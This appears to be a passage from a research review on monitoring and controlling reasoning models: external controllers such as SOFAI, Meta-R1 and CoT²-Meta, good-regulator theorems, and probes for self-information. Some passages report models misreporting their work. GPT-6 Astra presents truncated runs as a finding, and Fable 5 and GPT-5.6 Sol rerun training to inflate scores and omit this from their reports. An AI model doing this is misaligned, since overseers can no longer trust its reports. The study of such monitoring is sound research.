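The comparison favours SOFAI-LM, because the reasoning model on its own got no feedback from the checker. In debugging, that feedback includes the failed test's input and expected output, which is new information about the task. In graph colouring, it can include a smaller problem made from the clashing points and a correct colouring for it, so the module does a little of the solving. It is also unclear which system is faster, because one passage of the paper describes the reasoning model as faster on average at colouring graphs and another describes it as much slower.

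A supplementary test comes closer to comparing outside monitoring with self-monitoring, because it uses the same model for both. Granite with feedback and no reasoning mode solved more colouring problems than Granite in reasoning mode without feedback, and it took less time on networks of 20 and 25 points. But a program can check a colouring almost instantly and without error, and the reasoning version could not use one. A fairer test would let the reasoning version call the checker itself.

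The fast model was not self-ignorant in this experiment, because its prompt stated "That was incorrect" and described the errors in its last attempt. But those errors are facts about a colouring, so an engineer could present the same colouring as a flawed example from an unnamed source, much as FunSearch's prompts leave out who wrote the earlier programs. Khandelwal and colleagues did not test whether feedback in that form would work as well.

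### A second model as supervisor

Meta-R1 uses a second language model as the monitor, so it doesn't need an exact checker. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-R1*, based the design on Nelson and Narens's two levels. It works in three stages:

1. The second model lists what the problem gives, what it asks for and what constraints apply. It rates the problem as easy, medium or hard, and the system uses that rating to choose a reasoning strategy and a limit on the number of steps.
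2. As the solver writes, a program counts certain words in each chunk of text. "Let" and "assume" often accompany derivations, while "wait" and "alternatively" often accompany a change of approach. If the share of such words exceeds a threshold, or if too many chunks have passed without a check, the second model examines the chunk for errors. It can then insert advice directly into the solver's text.
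3. If the solver reaches its step limit, the system makes it answer, much as budget forcing does.

For example, six words such as "wait" in a chunk of 400 tokens make a share of 1.5%, which would trigger a check if the threshold were 1%. Dong and colleagues tested the system on GSM8K, AIME24 and MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. With a 14-billion-parameter solver, the averages were:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
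|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | 84.0% | 5,691 |
| S-GRPO (training the solver to finish early) | 84.7% | 3,194 |
| Meta-R1 | 85.7% | 3,831 |
| Meta-R1 Pro, a variant | 87.0% | 3,941 |

Meta-R1 raised accuracy slightly and used about a third fewer tokens than the solver alone. The largest proportional reduction was on GSM8K's easy problems, from 2,129 tokens to 691. S-GRPO is a more useful comparison here because it trains the solver to control its own effort. It used fewer tokens than Meta-R1 but scored a point lower, so the results are too close to show a clear advantage for either an internal or an external controller. With a 32-billion-parameter solver, Meta-R1 improved accuracy less, from 87.4% for the solver alone to 88.2%.

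This solver had even more self-knowledge than SOFAI-LM's. Its system prompt explains the kind of advice it will receive, and the monitor relies partly on words like "wait", which reasoning models often write when they recheck their own work. If an engineer removed that habit from the solver, the monitor would lose one of its signals.

CoT²-Meta supervises several lines of reasoning at once. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CoT²-Meta*, arrange partial solutions as a tree, and a controller decides whether to extend, drop or repair a branch, stop with an answer, or abstain. It scores each branch as

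*v* = λ · *v*_out + (1 − λ) · *v*_proc

where *v*_out is the confidence in the answer, *v*_proc is a rating of the reasoning so far, and λ sets the balance between them. To choose a branch, the controller adds a bonus for those it has rarely tried:

score = *v* + β · √(ln(*N* + 1) / (visits + 1))

*N* is the number of choices so far, and β sets the size of the bonus. Suppose β is 0.2 and the controller has made ten choices. A branch with a value of 0.65 and five visits scores 0.78, while one with a value of 0.60 and one visit scores 0.82. The controller therefore picks the second branch, although its value is lower.

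Ma and colleagues gave every method the same maximum budget, including the controller's model calls. Across 15 benchmarks with Claude 4.5 as the solver, CoT²-Meta averaged 79.3%. The best alternative, a tree search called ReST-MCTS, averaged 76.3%, and choosing the best of 16 separate attempts averaged 71.6%. The gain over ReST-MCTS ranged from 1.1 points on GSM8K to 5.2 on GPQA.

Of the three studies, this one best controls for budget, but it compares the system only with a single chain of reasoning, repeated sampling and other searches, not with a solver trained to manage its own effort. The result is evidence that careful control of a search beats cruder control at the same budget. The solver also had some means of monitoring itself, since one strategy the system can assign it is to verify its work, and the controller may pass its own signals into the solver's context.

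### How well models ration their own effort

Dean and Boddy's controller divides a budget between problems using a record of the solver's past performance. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, tested whether reasoning models can divide a budget themselves. They gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with point values shown and one token budget for the whole exam. The models could answer in any order, skip questions and return to them later. Five were open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the other two were DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro.

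The models mostly worked from top to bottom. The correlation between a question's position and when the model worked on it was 0.68, where 1 would mean exactly the printed order. Point values had almost no effect on the order or on how many tokens a question received. The next table shows how the results changed as exams got longer. Coverage is the share of questions that received real work, meaning at least 200 tokens or more than one visit. The last column compares the models' own division of the budget with an equal split, where each question gets the same number of tokens in a separate prompt.

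| Questions | Correlation of tokens with position | Correlation of tokens with point value | Coverage, open-weight models | Own division minus equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 80% | +2.6 points |
| 10 | −0.38 | 0.04 | 61% | −0.4 points |
| 20 | −0.48 | 0.11 | 40% | −5.0 points |

DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro concentrated their effort even more, and covered only 23% and 29% of the 20-question exams.

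The models did not make up for low coverage by choosing the best questions to work on. Fan and colleagues ran each question separately with a limit of 40,960 tokens, then divided its point value by the number of tokens the model used. By this measure, a 10-point question that takes 2,000 tokens is a better choice than a 15-point question that takes 6,000. Questions that the model still got wrong were given a value of zero. On ten-question exams with random point values, the models' choices overlapped 59% with the best possible set, the same as chance, and 76% with the first questions on the page. The models spent about 32% of their tokens on questions that the same model failed even with the generous limit.

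Telling the open-weight models to plan raised their coverage of 20-question exams from 40% to 54%, but they still largely followed the printed order. In another test, easy questions were worth the most points. When the hard ones came first, the two DeepSeek-V4 models kept roughly to the printed order and scored 16 to 19 points lower than when the easy ones came first. An outside controller with a reasonable estimate of the questions' difficulty could avoid that loss by sorting them.

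The equal split is about the crudest outside controller possible, because it uses no information about the solver, the difficulty or the point values. On five-question exams, it scored an average of 2.6 points lower than the models' own division, though it scored lower for only four of the seven models. This is the closest these studies come to measuring a loss from taking control away from the solver. One likely reason is that models spent more tokens on harder questions in short exams, which an equal split cannot do. On 20-question exams, the equal split scored higher for all seven models. Separate prompts also prevent questions from interfering with one another, so the allocation may not account for the whole 5-point gain.

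### Work that nobody can check cheaply

An external controller can regulate a solver's effort using little more than a token count. Judging the quality of an answer is harder when there is no exact checker, and one might expect an external judge to be at a greater disadvantage there because the solver has at least followed its own reasoning.

Automated judges have trouble rating research ideas. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, reports on a survey that asked scientists to rate ideas that language models had derived from their preprints. Invitations went to authors of 121,640 preprints, and 6,749 scientists provided ratings. Automated evaluators, including leading models, agreed only weakly with these ratings, and adding retrieved literature or asking the model to adopt a scientist's persona barely helped. But a 14-billion-parameter model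 trained on the ratings beat the leading models by up to 27% and closed the gap to the consistency of human peer reviewers. An outside judge can therefore learn to rate research ideas, provided that thousands of expert ratings are available to train it.

How much is lost by moving monitoring outside the solver also depends on how well the solver would have judged its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. This result doesn't show how well the models could have judged their work. Measuring that would require asking each model to grade its own output and comparing its grades with Epoch's.

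Even with a separate critic, the best AI agent failed most projects in a test of real freelance work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, it completed 15.8% of them to a standard that human evaluators judged at least as good as a professional's, up from 2.5% for the best agent at the benchmark's release. The Decoder describes the newer agent's setup, in which a second agent reviews the work as a demanding client would and the first then revises it. The 15.8% rate doesn't show how much the critic contributed, because measuring that would require running the same agent without one.

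### Errors in the middle of a long task

A final check comes too late when an early mistake has wasted days of work or spoiled the data. The solver is in a good position to catch such a mistake, because its context contains the steps that led up to it. An outside monitor has to read those steps too. If a solution has 20 chunks of 500 tokens and the monitor rereads everything so far after each chunk, it reads 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 105,000 tokens to supervise 10,000. If it stores its intermediate results, it can process each token only once, but it still has to read the whole solution.

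Meta-R1 avoids most of that reading by giving the second model only the chunk that triggered the check and what it needs from the original problem. This saves computation, but an internally consistent chunk can still contradict something the solver established much earlier. Meta-R1's tests used mathematics problems that took a few thousand tokens on average, so they provide little evidence about projects that last for days.

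Models can also miss such errors in their own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra evaluated other models. It set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An outside rule that halts an experiment when more than 5% of runs come back empty would have caught this, but only if an engineer had thought of the rule beforehand. Self-monitoring should help most with errors that nobody anticipated. This example shows that it can miss them, but one failure can't establish how often models do catch their own errors.

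A solver on a long task could also learn from its earlier attempts. Epoch AI tests for this by having models play the complex board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that there was little evidence of such learning. If a solver makes little use of its own record, moving that record to an outside database should lose little. That could change as models improve.

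### Choosing what to ask or look up

Whether to look up a fact depends on whether the solver can recall it. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a search carries a penalty of 0.1 and always finds the right answer, and the solver can recall 70% of the facts it needs. A controller that has only the 70% figure should search every time, because guessing would carry an average penalty of 0.3. A controller that could identify exactly which facts the solver would recall would search only for the other 30%, reducing the average penalty from 0.1 to 0.03. Knowledge of the solver's memory therefore saves at most 0.07 per question. The measured advantage of a solver's own hidden states in predicting factual recall is only a few hundredths of AUROC, so the realistic loss should be much smaller, and a probe might recover some of it.

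Choosing a question to ask can require more than this. If a user requests a flight to Paris without giving a date, any capable module can notice the omission, because the missing information is part of the task. But a solver halfway through a proof may need a bound on one particular sum only because of the route it has taken. To ask for that bound, an outside module would have to follow the argument almost as closely as the solver does. Separating the monitor from the solver is plausibly a disadvantage here, but the experiments above don't measure it. SOFAI-LM and Meta-R1 have no step for requesting missing information, and none of CoT²-Meta's five actions does this.

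### What a narrow interface leaves out

A monitor that receives only the final answer misses any useful information in the solver's working. Xiao and colleagues' correctness predictor, for instance, did much better when it could read the full response. But passing on more information does not always help. Khandelwal and colleagues varied what SOFAI-LM passed to the reasoning model when the fast model failed. In debugging, including the fast model's best attempt or its full history raised the success rate, though it took more time. In graph colouring, the reasoning model did best with only the original problem. This remained true when Granite was used as both models, so even a solver's own failed attempts could hinder it. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that old attempts help when a local repair is enough, but get in the way when the whole solution may have to change.

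Some important facts about how a solver reached its result never appear in its answer. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training technique. Both models reran nearly identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to produce a good score. If ten runs are equally good and their scores follow a normal distribution, the best will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Fable 5's report mentioned its reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them.

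A monitor with only those reports would have had little chance of spotting the inflated scores. The problem was clear from the transcripts, where Fable 5 had written that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both models wrote in their transcripts that rerunning would inflate the scores, but neither corrected for it in its report. Self-monitoring during the work therefore did not make the results reliable, but it left a written record that an outsider could use.

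## Does outside control remove the self-model or only move it?

A monitor that reads a solver's transcripts and keeps a record of what it finds gradually builds up a description of that solver. If the two run as one system, the system then contains a description of part of itself. An engineer who wanted a solver without a self-model may only have moved the self-model into the controller. The argument has four steps:

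1. To control a solver well, a controller has to predict it, for instance how likely it is to succeed with more time.
2. To predict the solver, the controller has to hold a model of it.
3. The controller and the solver are parts of one system.
4. That system therefore contains a model of one of its own parts, and the model guides what the system does.

Experiments support the first step for some jobs and not for others. Stopping rules depend on the solver, since Wang, Suresh and colleagues' lower threshold became unreliable when the runs were longer. But a proof kernel doesn't need to predict the solver. Judging ordinary answers lies in between. Xiao and colleagues' shared predictor worked well even on a solver outside its training records, so general knowledge of questions and answers must have made up much of what it used.

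### SOFAI's model of self

In SOFAI (Slow and Fast AI), a well-known design, the engineers deliberately put the self-model in the controller and named it. The design draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2021) describes fast solvers that answer every problem immediately from past experience and attach a confidence to each answer. Slow solvers reason or search, and run only when a metacognitive module calls them.

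That module consults a store called the "model of self", which holds the solvers' past decisions on particular tasks, the rewards those decisions earned, and the time and memory they took. The store also holds a smaller record of the module's own past use of resources, because its own decisions take time too.

The module decides in two phases. The first is quick. If too little time or memory remains for a careful decision, or if the fast solver's confidence is high enough for the reward at stake, the module accepts the fast answer. Otherwise the second phase calls the slow solver when

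expected reward of slow solver − expected reward of fast answer > expected cost of slow solver

This is the value of computation again, with numbers from the model of self. To estimate the fast answer's reward, the module multiplies the reward it expects from past experience by the solver's confidence. If the expected reward is 0.9 and the confidence is 0.6, the estimate is 0.54. If the slow solver's expected reward is 0.85 and the penalty for using it is 0.2, the module calls it because the gain of 0.31 exceeds the penalty. At a confidence of 0.8, the gain would be only 0.13, so the module would keep the fast answer.

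Fabiano, Horesh and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Slow Planning*, turned this into a program for planning problems, where a solver must find a sequence of actions that achieves a list of goals. With its default settings, the program works as follows:

1. The fast solver proposes a plan and states its confidence.
2. If the system has already solved at least 20 problems of this type, the module multiplies the confidence by the fast solver's past correctness, which is the average share of goals that its plans achieved. (It skips this discount until the fast solver has 20 solutions of its own on record.) If the result is at least 0.6, the module accepts the plan, provided that it achieves at least half the goals.
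3. Otherwise the module looks up how long problems of this difficulty have usually taken, and divides that by the time left. If the ratio is above 1, the slow planner probably can't finish, so the module tries the fast plan.
4. In 4% of the remaining cases, it tries the fast plan anyway to gain experience.
5. In the rest, it counts the goals that the fast plan achieves. If the plan achieves fewer than half, the module calls the slow planner. If it achieves more, the module calls the slow planner only when

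1 − 0.4 × (usual time / time left) > (share of goals achieved) × (past correctness)

Suppose the fast solver is 80% confident and its past correctness is 0.7. The product is 0.56, just too low for step 2. If such problems usually take 15 seconds and 50 seconds are left, the left side of the formula is 0.88. A plan that achieves three of four goals makes the right side 0.75 × 0.7, or about 0.53, so the module calls the slow planner.

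Under this formula, the module would call the slow planner even if the plan had achieved all four goals, because the right side would be 0.7. The slow planner might find a shorter plan, but it can't achieve more goals. Discounting a plan for past mistakes by the planner that produced it makes sense when nobody has checked the plan, but here the module has already counted the goals this plan achieves.

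Fabiano and colleagues tested SOFAI on 700 problems about stacking blocks, with 60 seconds for each. The slow planner alone solved 586, and the best version of SOFAI solved 671, although it took longer on average (18.5 seconds against 12.3). On 240 harder problems, which involve what several agents know about one another, the slow planner solved 149 and SOFAI solved 222. A problem could count as solved when the plan achieved only some of its goals, which favours SOFAI, because the slow planner tends to return a complete plan or none. A version whose fast solver picked an old plan at random still solved 181 of the harder problems. All these versions kept the model of self and varied the fast solver, so the results don't measure what the model of self contributed. SOFAI's controller has an explicit model of its solvers, but these results don't show that good control requires one.

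### What Conant and Ashby proved

A theorem from Conant and Ashby (1970) seems to support the second step of the argument, from prediction to a model, but the paper's title, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, is a stronger claim than the proof supports. Nelson and Narens relied on this theorem when they gave the meta level a model of the object level.

In Conant and Ashby's setting, a system is in some state *s*, a regulator responds with an action *r*, and the two together determine an outcome *z*. They count regulation as successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by entropy. Semantic entropy is the same measure applied to clusters of answers.

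They proved that, among regulators that minimize the entropy of outcomes, the simplest chooses its action by a fixed rule from the system's state, *r* = *h*(*s*). Suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, and that the two lead to different outcomes. It could then lower the entropy by more often taking the action that leads to the more common outcome. For example, two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit, while a 60–40 split has 0.97. But the entropy was already at its minimum, so this can't happen. All the actions that the regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and a designer can drop all but one of them without changing any result.

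A "model" in this theorem is therefore only a fixed rule from states to actions. Conant and Ashby conceded that other regulators can do equally well without being models, but called them unnecessarily complex. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), the AI researcher John Wentworth objected that a regulator that merely copies its input counts as a model, and that the proof assumes the regulator has perfect information about the system. Even without that assumption, the theorem shows at most that the regulator behaves as if it first works out the system's state, which doesn't mean that it does so internally.

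A later post, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, extends the entropy result to regulators with imperfect information. It also stresses that the theorem concerns behaviour, not internal structure, and that in some settings a good regulator may respond the same way to every input. For example, a controller that ends every run at 10,000 tokens would be a good regulator if the only outcome that mattered was whether a run exceeded that limit. One commenter objected that low entropy does not guarantee a desirable outcome, and pointed out that a room thermostat regulates temperature without modelling or learning anything.

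### When a controller does need a model

Wentworth also proved a version in which the regulator has to store something that deserves to be called a model. Suppose a controller reviews a solver's record today and decides tomorrow whether to allow another attempt. If a success would improve the answer by 0.3 and an attempt always costs 0.05, as in the earlier example, the controller needs to keep only one bit overnight, recording whether the chance of success is above or below the break-even point. But if tomorrow's cost could be anything from 0 to 0.3, any two different estimates of that chance would lead to different decisions for some value of the cost, so the controller has to keep the estimate itself.

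Wentworth's conclusion requires a regulator that decides optimally, receives some information early and some later, and stores as little as possible in between. The later information must also be varied enough that any difference in belief could affect the decision. Such a regulator stores the equivalent of the full probability distribution over the system's states, given the early evidence. Real controllers seldom meet these conditions. SOFAI, for example, stores far more than the minimum and doesn't decide optimally. Still, the theorem explains why a controller that faces many kinds of decision tends to need a richer model of its solver than one that faces a single kind.

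Control theory has a related result, the internal model principle. Suppose a device cancels a steady hum by producing the opposite sound wave. Once the hum is gone, the device's error signal is zero, so it has to keep producing the wave without help from outside. Its internal workings must then reproduce the pattern of the hum. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out four assumptions behind an abstract version of this result:

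- The environment, which causes the disturbances, receives no input from the controller or from the thing it controls.
- The controller succeeds. From any starting point, the whole system eventually reaches the target states and stays there.
- Once the system is there, the controller runs on its own and no longer reacts to the thing it controls.
- Each state of the environment then goes with exactly one state of the whole system.

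Baltieri and colleagues consider the last two assumptions strong, and the fourth hard to motivate. The explainer *The Internal Model Principle* supports the third by pointing out that a controller that responds only to errors receives no signal when there are none. That reasoning doesn't fit a controller that decides when a solver should stop. Every problem is different, so a stopping rule has to keep reading the solver's confidence throughout each run. So the principle doesn't show that the rule contains a model of the solver.

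Baltieri and colleagues used only the first three assumptions to derive a version in which the controller models the whole system, including itself. This supports the relocation argument less than it appears to, because their "model" is a mapping that reduces the states of the whole system to those of the controller. The mapping exists in an outside designer's description and need not correspond to any mechanism inside the controller.

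### Doorstops and detectives

The most general of these theorems also has the weakest notion of a model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues start with a controller in state *x*, an environment in state *y*, and an observer who decides which pairs (*x*, *y*) are good. The controller is a good regulator if some non-empty set *R* of good pairs has the property that the two systems, once in *R*, never leave it. The observer can then define

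ψ(*x*) = all the states *y* for which (*x*, *y*) is in *R*

and treat ψ(*x*) as the controller's belief that the environment is in one of those states. Virgo and colleagues proved that these beliefs change consistently. After each new input, the set still includes every state that the previous belief and the input leave possible. Any good regulator can therefore be interpreted as having a model of its environment, with no further assumptions.

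The model may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" never changes. The interpretation captures something real when the belief changes with evidence, as when a detective rules out suspects. A fixed token cap is close to the doorstop, because its count rises during a run but never rules out anything about whether the solver is near an answer. The theorem also covers only deterministic systems that stay in the good set forever, so it doesn't strictly apply to a router that chooses well 90% of the time.

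This proves the second step, but in a sense so weak that even a doorstop satisfies it. It also exposes a gap later in the argument. The observer chooses where one system ends and the next begins, and neither way of drawing the boundary here yields a system that models itself. If the boundary encloses only the controller, the solver is part of the environment, and the controller has a model of something other than itself. If it encloses both, the theorem provides a model of the problems they face, because the model is always of the environment, even when a system regulates its own internal state.

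The relocation argument assigns the model identified under the narrow boundary to the whole system inside the wide one. That may be legitimate, since people have self-knowledge even if one part of the brain does the monitoring and another the remembering. But no theorem or experiment settles whether a part's model belongs to the whole, because that depends on how we choose to use the term "self-model".

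### How much do different controllers model?

Since almost any controller has a model in some sense, it is more useful to compare how much each one contains. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, measures this by the information that a regulator *R* shares with the world *W* it regulates:

*M*(*W* : *R*) = *K*(*W*) + *K*(*R*) − *K*(*W*, *R*)

Here *K* is the length of the shortest program that produces a full description of something. If a solver takes 1,000 bits to describe from scratch and 980 with its controller at hand, the controller contains 20 bits about the solver. Ruffini proved that when a regulator makes its world's output much simpler than it would otherwise be, the regulator and the world are likely to share more than a little information. Nobody can compute *K* exactly, but a practical substitute is to ask how much a stranger could learn about the solver by reading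 its controller. A related test is to swap the solver for another and see what goes wrong.

| Controller | What a reader could learn about the solver | Likely effect of swapping the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed token cap | At most, roughly how long its runs are | The cap still works, but may be too low or too high |
| Fitted temperature | How overconfident its scores are, as one number | Confidence no longer matches accuracy |
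| Stopping rule with thresholds | How its confidence relates to its errors, and how fast that confidence rises | Runs end too early or too late |
| Router | Which kinds of problem it solves, and often how quickly | Problems go to the wrong solver |
| Correctness model that receives solver names and histories | Which questions it tends to get wrong, and which signs in its answers give this away | Predictions under the old name become unreliable |

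A fitted temperature describes its solver, but the wrapper uses it only to divide scores. A router's record can be used for many decisions. SATzilla's predicted running times, for instance, could also help set deadlines or decide which solver to retire. By Wentworth's reasoning, this flexibility separates a real model from a setting that happens to suit one solver. It seems reasonable to draw the line between stopping rules and routers, which puts SOFAI's model of self with the routers.

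A module's size is a poor guide to its place in the table. Xiao and colleagues' shared predictor has 8 billion parameters, but it worked with an unfamiliar solver, which suggests that much of what it learned was not about particular solvers. A list of one solver's results on 500 past problems could contain more information about that solver than the predictor does.

### Does it matter where the model is?

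A defender of outside control can accept that the self-model has moved and still see an advantage. Byrnes was concerned about a system that represents its own outputs and their effects on people, and plans accordingly. SOFAI's planning controller compares a few numbers to pick a solver, and has no representation of its readers. Its record is a set of statistics under a label such as "S1", and changing the label wouldn't change its decisions. A controller this small is also easy to inspect. Anyone can see the odd treatment of correct plans in Fabiano and colleagues' formula from a few lines of arithmetic, whereas nobody can read a language model's weights that way.

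This defence works best for the simpler controllers. A correctness model built on a language model may output only one number, but it is as hard to inspect as many solvers. Xiao and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as both a solver and a correctness model.

Critics can reply that people are affected by what the whole system does, wherever it stores its information. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence*, a later account of the SOFAI architecture, describes a good example, a version that finds its way across a grid with hidden penalties. After every 25 routes, the module searches the most recent fifth of its stored routes for those in which the fast solver made a move. It replays each one from that move onwards with the slow solver alone, and uses the difference in results to adjust how readily it calls the slow solver. Over 500 routes on each of ten grids, the average penalty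 was 156, compared with 208 for the slow solver alone and 622 for the fast one. The system also took less than half the slow solver's time. The system as a whole reviewed its past choices and changed how it made later ones, although the module made the comparisons and the slow solver only supplied moves for the replays.

The critics' other point is that feedback can carry the model back into the solver. How much gets through depends on what the controller sends and how long the solver keeps it. A signal that simply ends a run leaves the solver no further computation in which to use it. Inserted text, such as "Wait" or SOFAI-LM's "That was incorrect", stays in the solver's context for the rest of the run. A change to the solver's memory or weights lasts longer, and SOFAI's design includes a learning step in which the module updates the fast solvers from experience. (Whether such training makes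 a solver take over its controller's job is a separate question.)

A narrow channel therefore protects less than it seems to. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, but 1,000 verdicts can carry 1,000 bits, enough to mark each of 1,000 topics as strong or weak. A solver could accumulate that record if it learns from its verdicts, but not if it is frozen and its context is cleared after each problem.

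In SOFAI's planning version, one type of fast solver searches the system's memory for the most similar past problem and reuses its plan. The memory also records which solver produced each plan and how well the plan worked. The fast solver's code uses only the problems and their plans, so the record of its reliability doesn't influence its answers. An engineer could remove that separation by changing a few lines.

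Experiments such as Stechly and colleagues' have shown that feedback changes a solver's answers. But they measured the number of correct answers and did not examine whether the solver formed a representation of itself. The SOFAI studies described here also did not test the safety claim, since they measured plan quality, penalties and time. Researchers could test it by keeping the solver and the controller the same, varying only whether the solver receives the controller's record, and looking for differences in manipulation or self-preservation.

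## Does a solver learn about itself even when nobody trains it to?

An engineer can freeze a solver and keep its controller's records away from it, but the solver may already have picked up information about itself during ordinary training. A solver has a self-model only if it contains information about itself, uses that information to decide what to do, and represents it as being about itself. These conditions are easy to confuse, and evidence that a solver meets one doesn't establish that it meets the next.

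### Calibration as a by-product

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model's confidence in the meaning of its answers matches how often it is right. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, much as Farquhar and colleagues did for semantic entropy. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the model's answer is Paris and its semantic confidence is 70%. A model is semantically calibrated if its most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, and likewise at every other level.

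Pretraining includes no task like this. It only adjusts the model to reduce a penalty, the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual text. But poor calibration increases the loss. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. If we treat all its other answers as one alternative, its average loss on these questions is

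−(0.6 × ln 0.7 + 0.4 × ln 0.3) ≈ 0.696

Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such correction would reduce its loss. They then assumed that a model picks up every easily learned correction during pretraining.

This correction is easy only if the model can estimate how likely it is to give each answer before it writes the first token. It has to lower the probability of every wording of an answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and its first word already affects which answer it will give. This estimate doesn't require knowing which answer is right. So if the theory is right, semantic calibration is a sign of self-information.

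The theory applies to base models, which have had only pretraining, when they answer directly. It gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning or preference tuning, because these reduce a different penalty. It also gives no reason to expect calibration when a model reasons step by step, because the model usually can't predict its answer before working it out. More than 650 tests, on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, largely supported the theory. Nearly all base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, including the smallest. Many models tuned to follow instructions were poorly calibrated, and these were typically overconfident.

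Base models that reasoned step by step through mathematics problems were underconfident. If 20 of a model's 50 solutions to a problem give the same answer and the rest are scattered, its confidence in that answer is only 40%, but the answer is nearly always right.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed cause. They trained a small adapter, a set of extra weights, to predict a model's answers from the question alone. Across five sizes of Qwen2.5 and three styles of answer, models whose adapters predicted well also tended to be well calibrated. This is only a correlation, but the theory predicts it. The theory does not cover most of the reasoning models in earlier sections, both because they have had further training and because they reason before answering.

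### Probing for correctness

Researchers often look for self-information with a linear probe, σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), which is the simplest kind. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and training has given the probe weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of 0.5. A hidden state of (0.8, 0.3) gives a sum of 1.8, which σ converts to an 86% chance that the answer is right, while (−0.2, 0.9) gives −0.8, or 31%. A linear probe can compute little on its own, so if it works, the solver must already have computed most of the information it uses.

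Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split a model's reasoning into chunks at words like "wait" or "alternatively", where the model continues after reaching an intermediate answer. They had another model grade each intermediate answer, then trained a probe to predict the grade from the hidden state at the end of the chunk. The probe could have an extra layer, but many of the best ones were linear.

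Across six open reasoning models, the probes' AUROC was mostly above 0.7 and their calibration error mostly 0.1 or less. The highest AUROC, above 0.9, came from a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME, but that test had only 25 problems. The signal was partly subject-specific. With an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on GSM8K reached an AUROC of 0.82 on GSM8K and 0.80 on the MATH dataset, but only 0.56 on logic puzzles.

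A probe on an ordinary instruction-tuned model with the same architecture did much worse, so training on long reasoning seems to strengthen the signal. That training didn't reward self-assessment, but it used solutions written by another reasoning model. Such solutions often contain rechecking, so the solver had many examples of self-assessment to imitate.

Some information about whether an answer will be correct is available even earlier, in the hidden states at the first output token. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, trained a random forest, a more flexible classifier than a linear probe, on these states and reported about 75% accuracy across six models. But always guessing the more common outcome is often nearly as accurate. On trivia questions, the classifier was more accurate than that guess by 5 points for Gemma 2 9B (78.5% against 73.5%) and by 21.5 points for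 Qwen 2.5 7B (78.2% against 56.7%). For Llama 3 8B, asking the model how confident it was in its answer was more accurate than using its hidden states (78.9% against 75.9%).

### Probing for progress

A controller would also benefit from knowing how close a solver is to finishing. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard, 2025) divided recorded reasoning into ten equal parts and trained linear probes to identify which part a token came from. The probes were right 27% to 36% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. On solutions longer than 16,000 tokens, which were not in the training data, accuracy fell to between 13% and 25%.

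Token position may explain part of this result. If most solutions are about 8,000 tokens long, a probe that reads only a token's position can predict that token 4,000 is near the middle. It would then fail on much longer solutions, which is roughly what happened. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as proof that the models track their progress.

Random sampling also limits how accurate any such probe can be. From the same hidden state after 3,000 tokens, a model might finish in another 1,000 tokens or another 3,000, depending on which words it samples. It would be 75% of the way through in the first case and 50% in the second.

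*ROM* (2026) has stronger controls for a related signal, the point at which useful reasoning turns into redundant checking. The researchers compared the 20 tokens on either side of this point in 61 solutions by Qwen3-8B. A classifier that used only position did no better than chance, and one that used only words and word pairs was right 63.4% of the time. A probe on the hidden states was right 84.6% of the time after the researchers removed the effect of wording. So the hidden states contain information beyond position and vocabulary, at least around that point.

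### What else could a probe be reading?

A probe could often predict a model's failures from the difficulty of the questions, without detecting anything about the model itself. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a test that mixes easy questions with questions about events after the model's training ended. A probe could score well on it just by detecting mentions of 2025. The paper therefore counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it outperforms a classifier using features of the question, such as its year, subject and length. It describes this comparison as the control that probing studies most often omit.

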